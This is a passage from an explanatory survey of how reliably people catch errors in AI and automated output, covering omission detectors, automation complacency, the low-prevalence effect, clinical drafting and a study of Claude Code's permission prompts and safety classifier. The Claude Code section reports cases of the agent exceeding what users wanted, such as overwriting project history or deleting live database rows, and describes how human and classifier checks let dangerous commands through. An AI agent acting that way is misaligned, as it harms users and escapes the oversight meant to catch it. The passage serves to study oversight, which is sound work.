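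Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented findings, because they don't remove anything from the list, so it would need an ordinary checker alongside it. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves, though they have published the prompts and the benchmark.

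The right-hand half of the table comes from 261 of the scribes' notes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census found none. Catch rates rose, but false alarms rose even more steeply for the two new methods. Real notes lack several facts rather than one, and some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the census was too strict to count. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Anyone installing such a checker would have to set its threshold using local notes.

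The pipeline costs about ten times as much, 45 cents a note against under 5, but it identifies which fact is missing. In the insurer's chain, summaries left out the decisive fact in 68 bad refusals. If a pipeline caught 24.6% of those omissions, it would put the fact back on the screen in about 17 cases. If handlers then caught 70% of those 17 instead of 5%, they would stop about 11 more bad refusals, for a total of 86 rather than 75. The 70% is invented, because a benchmark without handlers can't measure it. The other 51 summaries would still reach handlers without the decisive fact, but now marked "passed".

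### Which facts are worth checking

A list that is too thorough makes the checker useless, because good notes leave out most of what people say. Fox and colleagues also tried a cruder version with about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

Some methods avoid the difficulty by having someone name the fact in advance. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how far this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is again chance, against 0.50 to 0.64 for checkers that only read the text. But rephrasing the fact also changed the probability. After a correction for this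 effect, a simpler version that makes one change per fact scored only 0.59 to 0.62. The method also couldn't have helped Lind unless someone already suspected that the cause of the staining mattered.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learn what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. They had a model label which sentences in the records of 5,000 hospital admissions were reflected in the clinicians' summaries. They then trained a smaller model to predict those choices. For a new admission, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers them.

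Two clinicians reviewed each method's ten strongest flags for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 flags as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of 250 for a pipeline that used a language model to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's flags and 17 of the pipeline's. OmitEHR's advantage is large, but the clinicians agreed on only half of its 141 confirmed flags. The review included no decoy flags, so it can't show how readily they would have confirmed a trivial one. Nobody read the full records to count what both methods missed.

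OmitEHR also learns clinicians' habits, including bad ones. If they have routinely left something important out of their summaries, the model will tend to rank it low. A similar tool trained on an insurer's old claims summaries would have the same problem with any explanation the claims handlers used to ignore.

Both clinicians confirmed at least one of OmitEHR's flags in 24 of the 25 summaries. That is far more than the 15.4% of scribe notes with a verified omission, but the two rates are hard to compare because a hospital stay produces hundreds of sentences to condense and the standards of review were different. The study did not test giving such a list of flags to the person who signs.

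### Filters that disagree with people

Machine stages can also recover something a person has wrongly rejected. Literature screening is a good place to look for this because people and models can sort the same papers independently. Researchers preparing a systematic review read hundreds of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full, and they make mistakes when they are tired.

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, compared human and LLM screening across six software engineering reviews and just over 1,000 papers. They examined 108 disagreements and attributed five to human error. In four of those, people had kept a paper they should have excluded. In the fifth, a model kept a relevant paper that a person had excluded, in a review that one researcher had screened alone. A model can therefore catch a person's mistaken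 exclusion, but one case is weak evidence that this happens often.

Much more often, models rejected papers that people had kept. At least one model did so in 49 of the disagreements, and the researchers blamed human error for only four of these. Often the abstract lacked the expected word. One abstract on estimating software costs didn't mention expert judgment. People kept the paper to be safe, but a model rejected it. Another model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count the company as part of the software industry. If a model had been the only filter, nobody would have looked again at the papers it rejected.

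A more generous filter would let more relevant papers through but leave people more to read. In one set of 445 papers, a researcher kept 33. Keeping every paper that either of two models accepted would have left 228 to read, whereas requiring three models to agree left 43. Mäntylä and colleagues looked only at disagreements, so none of these counts would include a relevant paper that the people and the models all rejected.

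## Experiments with planted errors: how often reviewers catch them

The handlers in the invented insurer's chain catch 70% of bad refusals when the decisive fact is on the screen. In experiments with planted errors, real reviewers' catch rates range from about 5% to above 90%. Some of the lowest rates are for errors that almost anyone would recognise if they looked.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

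In an early and influential aviation psychology experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions on a PC-based flight simulator. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

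After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the machine's quality may matter less than whether its behaviour ever gives people a reason to check it again.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The failures were evidently visible, but steering and fuel management had competed for people's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found the same pattern across later experiments. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, it affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. An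 insurer that responds to a wrong refusal by telling its handlers to pay more attention should therefore not expect much improvement. Relieving them of competing tasks, such as answering the telephone, might help more.

### When bad cases are rare

Lind's handler would face another difficulty even without automation, because nearly all the cases are fine. In a 2005 study by the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have since found it in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and American airport screeners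 among the people susceptible to it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell bad cases from good ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting a case. Earlier studies consistently found that the rarity of bad cases mainly affects the criterion rather than sensitivity.

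Suppose a reviewer's suspicion averages 0 for good cases and 2.5 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The distance between the averages, written *d′*, is the reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell good cases from bad. A reviewer who rejects everything above 1.25 catches 89% of bad cases and wrongly rejects 11% of good ones. Raising the cut-off to 1.95 lowers the catch rate to 71% and the false alarm rate to just under 3%, but sensitivity stays the same.

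Part of this shift is sensible, because under the override rule reviewers need stronger evidence when bad cases are rarer. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. But if sensitivity stays the same, urging reviewers to be stricter will increase false alarms as well as catches.

Reviewers also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traced many misses to haste. People often knew they had missed a target but had already answered, and they could fix the mistake when the experiment let them correct their last response. An "undo" button might let a claims handler fix some of these errors, but it would not help a handler whose mind had wandered. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to that cause. Their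 experiment compared targets that appeared in 10% and 50% of searches, so it did not test targets as rare as those in many real queues.

The effect has been hard to eliminate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second person working on the same search. The only one that increased detection was adding bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, to the long stretches of rare ones, and it also increased false alarms. An organisation that plants errors in its queue as a routine audit may get a little of this benefit.

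Feedback can also strengthen the low-prevalence effect, as Caruso and colleagues report from several experiments in which people learned after each case whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, they learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the reverse and broaden their idea of a bad case as real ones become rarer. Claims handlers seldom hear what became of an approval, so the effect might be weaker in their work than in the laboratory, or it might be just as strong if they take silence to mean that they were right.

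The overall error rate in a queue may not show how rare each kind of error is. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, if 2% of an insurer's recommendations are wrong, an error like the one in Lind's case, involving old staining from an unrelated leak, might occur only once in several thousand cases, and a handler who is very good at spotting common mistakes could still miss it.

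### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a much larger test of reviewers. It compares two modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which writes code and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the developer approves or rejects the command. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) makes most of these decisions.

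A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

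Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with automation complacency, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the planted command's position. The later figure could partly reflect who was still being tested, since people who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt when slower colleagues have not.

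The study doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, so it is hard to say how close they came to rubber-stamping. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at about that rate, they could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones early in a session, but after 50 prompts they rejected dangerous commands only slightly more often than safe ones.

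The experiment's setup probably lowered the catch rate. The code was not the testers' own, and if they believed the test environment contained nothing worth protecting, they stood to lose almost nothing by approving a command that would wipe it. Under the earlier decision rule, that gave them little reason to reject it. Someone about to lose a month of their own work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

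Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and it published the results in the article announcing auto mode as the default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests wear people down and that the classifier is the better solution. But he noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

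### How much a second layer adds

An organisation that uses both a classifier and a human reviewer might reasonably hope that the classifier will catch 89% and the person will catch some of the rest. Anthropic reports that testers rejected 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
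| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If *c*₁ is the first layer's catch rate and *c*₂ is the second layer's catch rate on the cases that the first one missed, then

combined catch rate = *c*₁ + (1 − *c*₁) × *c*₂.

The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5%, so the two layers together caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Using the testers' overall rate of 13.6% for *c*₂ would overstate the combined catch rate at 90.5%, because it implies that they stopped about 16 of the 116.

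The testers were therefore least useful on the commands where their review was needed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the probability of six or fewer catches would have been less than 1%. But that calculation treats the 1,053 commands as separate cases, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the 116 could be many copies of a handful of innocent-looking commands, and the result would be less certain than it seems.

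Innocent-looking commands are also the most natural explanation for the overlap, since they are hard for anyone to catch. The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so it can't have influenced them. Something similar happens when the same person looks twice. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a fair chance of finding them, but tend to miss faint targets again. A second reviewer helps more with lapses of attention than with cases that are hard to recognise as bad.

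The 5% comes from comparing two separate sets of decisions, so it only estimates what a person would do after a real filter. The classifier would remove most of the dangerous commands, and their rarity should lower the catch rate. If it also removed most of the prompts, the person would be less tired, which should raise the catch rate. The study didn't test people under either condition.

In auto mode, commands that the classifier allows run without a prompt, so all 116 would have run without human review. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Replacing the testers with the classifier would have lost 6 catches and gained 800 across these 1,053 commands.

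Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, gives a reason to think that people might add more in real work. The company tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few actions the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

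Users know what they meant by a request, but a tester working on a stranger's code may not, so a developer who reads the prompt could catch a kind of error that the classifier tends to miss. The post warns that auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still recommends that people review such changes themselves. But careful review is hard to get because people's attention can lapse, while the classifier's does not. The classifier also wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

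### Commands approved, plans rejected

Anthropic's usage data show that developers doing their own work approve 97% of permission prompts. A low override rate alone doesn't show how carefully people read what they approve.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 5% of active users, the rule allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. These users had decided that the prompts were not worth reading and had removed the sign-off altogether.

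The same people behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan before starting work, rejecting 39% of plans. This isn't a catch rate either, because a user can reject a sound plan after a change of mind, but it shows that developers are willing to say no. A plan arrives once, at the start of a task, and concerns something the developer has an opinion about, whereas a permission prompt may be the eightieth that day and concern a command whose purpose is obscure. Rejecting a wrong plan also saves work, while rejecting a command interrupts work already under way.

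Anthropic also looked for actual damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison involved real stakes, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may work on different projects. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

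### Reviewing after a machine has reviewed

Anthropic's testers judged each command without seeing the classifier's assessment. In many layered pipelines, though, the reviewer starts from an earlier stage's assessment, as Lind's handler does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this changes what people find. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The problems ranged from misleading documentation to faulty logic. In one program, the code for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8.

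For a third of the reviews, the developer had only the program. For another third, the developer also received a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that correctly listed every planted problem, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told the developer it was generated automatically.

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers kept 89% of the issues it raised, and their finished reviews identified a median of 50% of the planted problems. Developers who worked without a machine review also found a median of 50%.

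GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems, and the developers added only about 8 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the problems it had missed. If they had found half of what it missed, the finished reviews would have contained about 71% of the planted problems. The calculation is approximate because it mixes an average with a median, but the shortfall is large.

Tufano and colleagues think that GPT-4's review narrowed the developers' search. Developers who had one mostly commented on lines it had already marked. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the group without GPT-4's help. But GPT-4 and the developers may also tend to find the same easy problems, in which case a combined review would add little even if the developer searched everywhere. The commented lines suggest that narrowing played a part, but the experiment doesn't show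 how large a part.

Reviews done with GPT-4's help raised 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 in the manual reviews. Two outside developers, rating severity from 1 to 3, gave the planted problems an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. A manager who counted comments would have seen an improvement, even though the reviewers were no better at finding the serious problems.

Starting from GPT-4's comments didn't save time either. Those reviews took 56 minutes on average and manual reviews took 42, a difference that could be due to chance. When the machine's list was complete, developers generally kept all of it but still took 57 minutes, because they had to check each comment against the code. They evidently weren't accepting the comments without reading them. But because the list contained every planted problem, these reviews don't show whether developers would have noticed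 a missing one.

The experiment had only 24 reviews in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Current models would find many more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did. That would improve the finished reviews, but it wouldn't necessarily make the developer better at finding what the model missed.

### Does it help to know that a machine did the work?

Developers might review AI-generated code less closely if they trust the tool, or more closely if they don't. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI label from the quality of the code. They gave 32 software practitioners four short files to review, all written by people. Some passages carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool, along with the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without the label. An eye tracker recorded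 where everyone looked.

Participants scrutinised labelled code at least as much as unlabelled code. They looked at it for longer, up to 60% longer for one 25-line passage, which meant about 15 extra seconds. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between stops with and without the label. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. Many participants said afterwards that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they spent more time on it.

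Some participants also changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI tended to check whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the file, while those who distrusted it focused on whether the logic was right. Two reviewers who saw the same label could therefore miss different errors.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately did not score whether participants found them. The extra 15 seconds may or may not have helped participants catch more errors. Participants also knew they were in a study with an eye tracker, and they reviewed only four files rather than dozens in an afternoon. The result is good evidence against the idea that an AI label by itself makes people careless. It is much weaker evidence about complacency, because nobody had used the fictional tool before.

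### Recruiters with a better and a worse assistant

If people relax because a machine is reliable, a less reliable machine might keep them alert. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model in which a worker can accept a machine's answer without effort or make the effort to work out the right one. Suppose the effort of checking cancels out a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If each of the machine's answers has an 88% chance of being right, the worker checks every time and is always right. If the chance is 92%, checking is no longer worth the effort, and the worker is right 92% of the time. The better machine therefore leads to worse decisions, even though the worker acts reasonably in both cases.

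Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so there was a correct answer for every candidate. Recruiters worked alone or with recommendations that were about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% accurate, and they knew which accuracy to expect. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

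Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 20 for those working alone and slightly less for those with the 85% system. Recruiters with the 75% system followed 53% of its recommendations, while those with the 85% system followed 74%.

The effect on recruiters' decisions is much less clear. Recruiters without help were right 72.3% of the time. The 85% system raised this by 2.1 percentage points and the 75% system by 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). The 75% system had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also included the recruiters' confidence, but this evidence was borderline (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06). The advantage came mostly from experienced recruiters, who relied more on their own judgment.

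Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters using the system that was right 85% of the time were themselves right only about 74% of the time, a result that popular retellings leave out. They were far from rubber-stamping the recommendations, but they would have done better by accepting every one. Out of every 100 recommendations, roughly 85 were right and 15 were wrong, and the recruiters rejected 26. To make 74 correct decisions, they must have rejected about 8 of the wrong recommendations and 18 of the right ones, which gives a catch rate of about 50% and a false alarm rate of just over 20%.

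The same calculation for the 75% system gives a catch rate of 95%, which is hard to believe. The stated accuracies were approximate and may not have held for the applications in the main analysis, so neither catch rate is reliable enough to reuse.

Collins expects the differences in time and effort to hold up in a repeat of the experiment, but not the difference in accuracy. He also notes that the instructions gave recruiters a description of each system as well as a percentage. They said that the 85% system had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% system had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have kept the recruiters attentive. If so, an organisation could keep its better system and describe it less favourably instead of installing a worse one.

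## Clinical decision support: experiments and hospital records

Software now drafts many doctors' replies to patients. When a patient writes through the clinic's online portal, the doctor sees the message with a suggested answer, and nothing goes out until the doctor sends it. More than 100 health systems use AI to help with these inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

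Biro and colleagues tested this sign-off in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts. The two factual errors were a misspelled medicine and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two errors were omissions. One draft overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

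In PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the four flawed drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error and at most nine sent any one draft unedited, at least four physicians per draft must have edited it but left the error in. In a log, those edits would look like active review.

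Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. No more than seven caught any single error, so for the average to be about a third, close to seven must have caught each of the other three. The physicians therefore caught roughly 35% of factual errors and 30% of omissions. Fox and colleagues call these rates roughly the same, but two errors of each kind are too few to rule out a real difference.

The physicians had the patients' messages as well as the drafts, and the messages contained the evidence they needed, so missing context doesn't explain the two overlooked emergencies. Either they skimmed the messages or they read them and trusted the drafts, but the catch rates don't show which. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

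All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the same signs while writing their own replies. No real patient was waiting for an answer either. But 22% of the drafts were flawed, probably a much higher share than in a working clinic, and people tend to miss more when bad cases are rarer.

Doctors in real clinics also discard most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. A doctor who writes a reply from scratch can't send the draft's mistake by accident, though having just read "stomach virus" may still influence the reply. Low use may therefore protect patients more than review does, but it may not last. In the pilot that began at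 17.5%, use had risen to 35.8% at a follow-up that also included nurses.

### Who removed the errors from dictated notes

Review appears to work far better on dictated notes. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One natural explanation is that the clinicians had been in the room and knew what the patient had told them, whereas Biro's physicians knew only what was on the screen.

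The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which attributes most of the correction to transcriptionists rather than the doctors who signed the notes. The study followed 217 notes dictated by 144 doctors at two American health organisations in 2016. Speech recognition produced a first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

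| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors. The doctors removed 20 of the remaining 41, or about half, assuming they introduced no new ones. Half is better than the third that Biro's physicians caught, but the advantage is much smaller than the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% suggests.

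This weakens the explanation about being in the room. The transcriptionists had not examined the patients, but they had the recording, and correcting the text was their job. The doctors had examined the patients and dictated the notes themselves, yet they left about half of the errors they received. The comparison isn't quite fair to the doctors, because the errors that reached them were ones a professional had already missed. Their memories had also had time to fade, since half the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature after coming back from transcription, and one waited 146 days.

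Some of the surviving errors were hard to see without the recording or a good memory of the dictation. One doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. Speech recognition dropped "as needed", which turned the instruction into one for a regular dose, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor caught the error. The resulting sentence looks normal, so a reviewer with only the note would lack the context to spot the omission. A doctor signing a day later may be in nearly the same position.

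Doctors could have caught other errors without relying on memory. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks around it for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Language models in the earlier poem experiments did much better when a marker showed them where a line was missing. The doctors also had a marker, so it is hard to explain why they signed these notes by anything except inattention or lack of time.

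Knowing the patient did help. Doctors added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37. Even with a perfect recording, a transcriptionist couldn't have supplied a finding that the doctor forgot to dictate. The error counts don't credit doctors for such additions because the researchers used the recording as their standard.

Reviewers also don't always need to have met the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes from consultations that an AI system or another clinician had held with patient actors. The reviewers could consistently correct invented content without direct contact with the actors. This finding comes from a qualitative evaluation rather than a measured catch rate, and the physicians complained that they couldn't easily contact the patient when something was unclear. Still, it suggests that access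 to good evidence can partly replace being present at the consultation.

Clinics that use AI scribes usually have no transcriptionist to check the software's notes before the doctor signs them. Today's scribes are much better than the speech recognition of 2016, but transcriptionists removed nine in ten significant errors, and doctors now do that work alone. Little is known about how well they do it. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 framework for training junior doctors, points out that studies of deployed scribes measure documentation time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. Asking doctors to report mistakes doesn't fill this gap, because they can't report errors they overlook. This limits the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them for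 errors.

### Wrong advice on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but included incorrect ones among the next 40. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply at every level of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society.

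Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop combines two effects. Radiologists lost the help that a correct suggestion would have given them, and some abandoned a judgment they would otherwise have got right. Only the second effect is automation bias, and to isolate it, researchers need to know how the same radiologists perform without any suggestions.

A trial in Pakistan has the same difficulty. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. That half named the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared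 with 90.5% in the other half.

If the errors did no damage in the three sound cases, the physicians were right in about 62% of the three flawed ones (the average of 90.5 and 62 is roughly 76). That is far below 90%, but still far from rubber-stamping. Consulting the AI was voluntary, so some physicians may have avoided an error by never reading it. The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make people immune to such errors, which fits the older finding that training does not prevent automation bias.

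*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more direct remedy in a similar trial in 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half of them also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The traffic light may have made physicians read more carefully, but it also gave them new evidence, since a red light meant that the other models had rated the recommendation poorly. An insurer couldn't expect the same benefit from a warning light that wasn't based on a separate assessment.

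Two studies measured how accurate people were without AI advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judging cases the AI got wrong were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with its advice. When the system withheld low-confidence advice, their accuracy returned to 62%, but they also missed more true diagnoses, perhaps because some took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

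In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing feedback from an AI. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall and 13.0 among students. On those figures, the AI would have to be wrong in about 74% of cases before it did more harm than good, or 58% for students. A hospital can therefore gain a great deal from an AI assistant even if its doctors are poor at catching the assistant's mistakes, but it can't rely on them to catch those mistakes.

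Experience may help, though the evidence is uneven. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how readers responded when software marked a harmless feature of a brain scan as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers rated 19 unremarkable with or without the mark.

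Only nine readers took part, so one unusually stubborn expert could have changed the group's result. But the task may also explain why these experts resisted and the mammography experts didn't. A mark points to a spot on an artery, where an expert can look and decide that nothing is wrong, whereas a BI-RADS category summarises the whole image and gives the reader no single place to check.

### Wrong together, or led astray

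In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those (78%). This may mean that pathologists often deferred to the model, but they could also have made some of the same errors without it.

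In 81 of the 93, however, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 readings changed from right to wrong. People often misread the same tissue that the software misreads, just as Anthropic's testers and its classifier both let through the same dangerous commands.

Twelve errors in more than 5,000 readings is a low rate for an otherwise helpful tool. The rate is less useful for judging how well pathologists resist bad advice, because they rarely received any. Of the 120 cases in which the model was wrong, they can have been right on their own in at most 39: the 12 in which they changed a correct diagnosis, plus the 27 in which they didn't match the model's error. The AI therefore drew them away from a correct diagnosis in at least about 31% of the cases in which it could have. A better model would cause fewer harmful changes, but that percentage might not fall.

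Doctors can also be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers, who give the final opinion on a mammogram after a first reading. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a human), because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers and the second readers didn't remove enough of them. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

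Relying too little on an accurate system can waste its benefits. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently weren't copying its answers, and like the recruiters with the 85% system, they would have done better by relying on it more.

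### Advice that comes with a source

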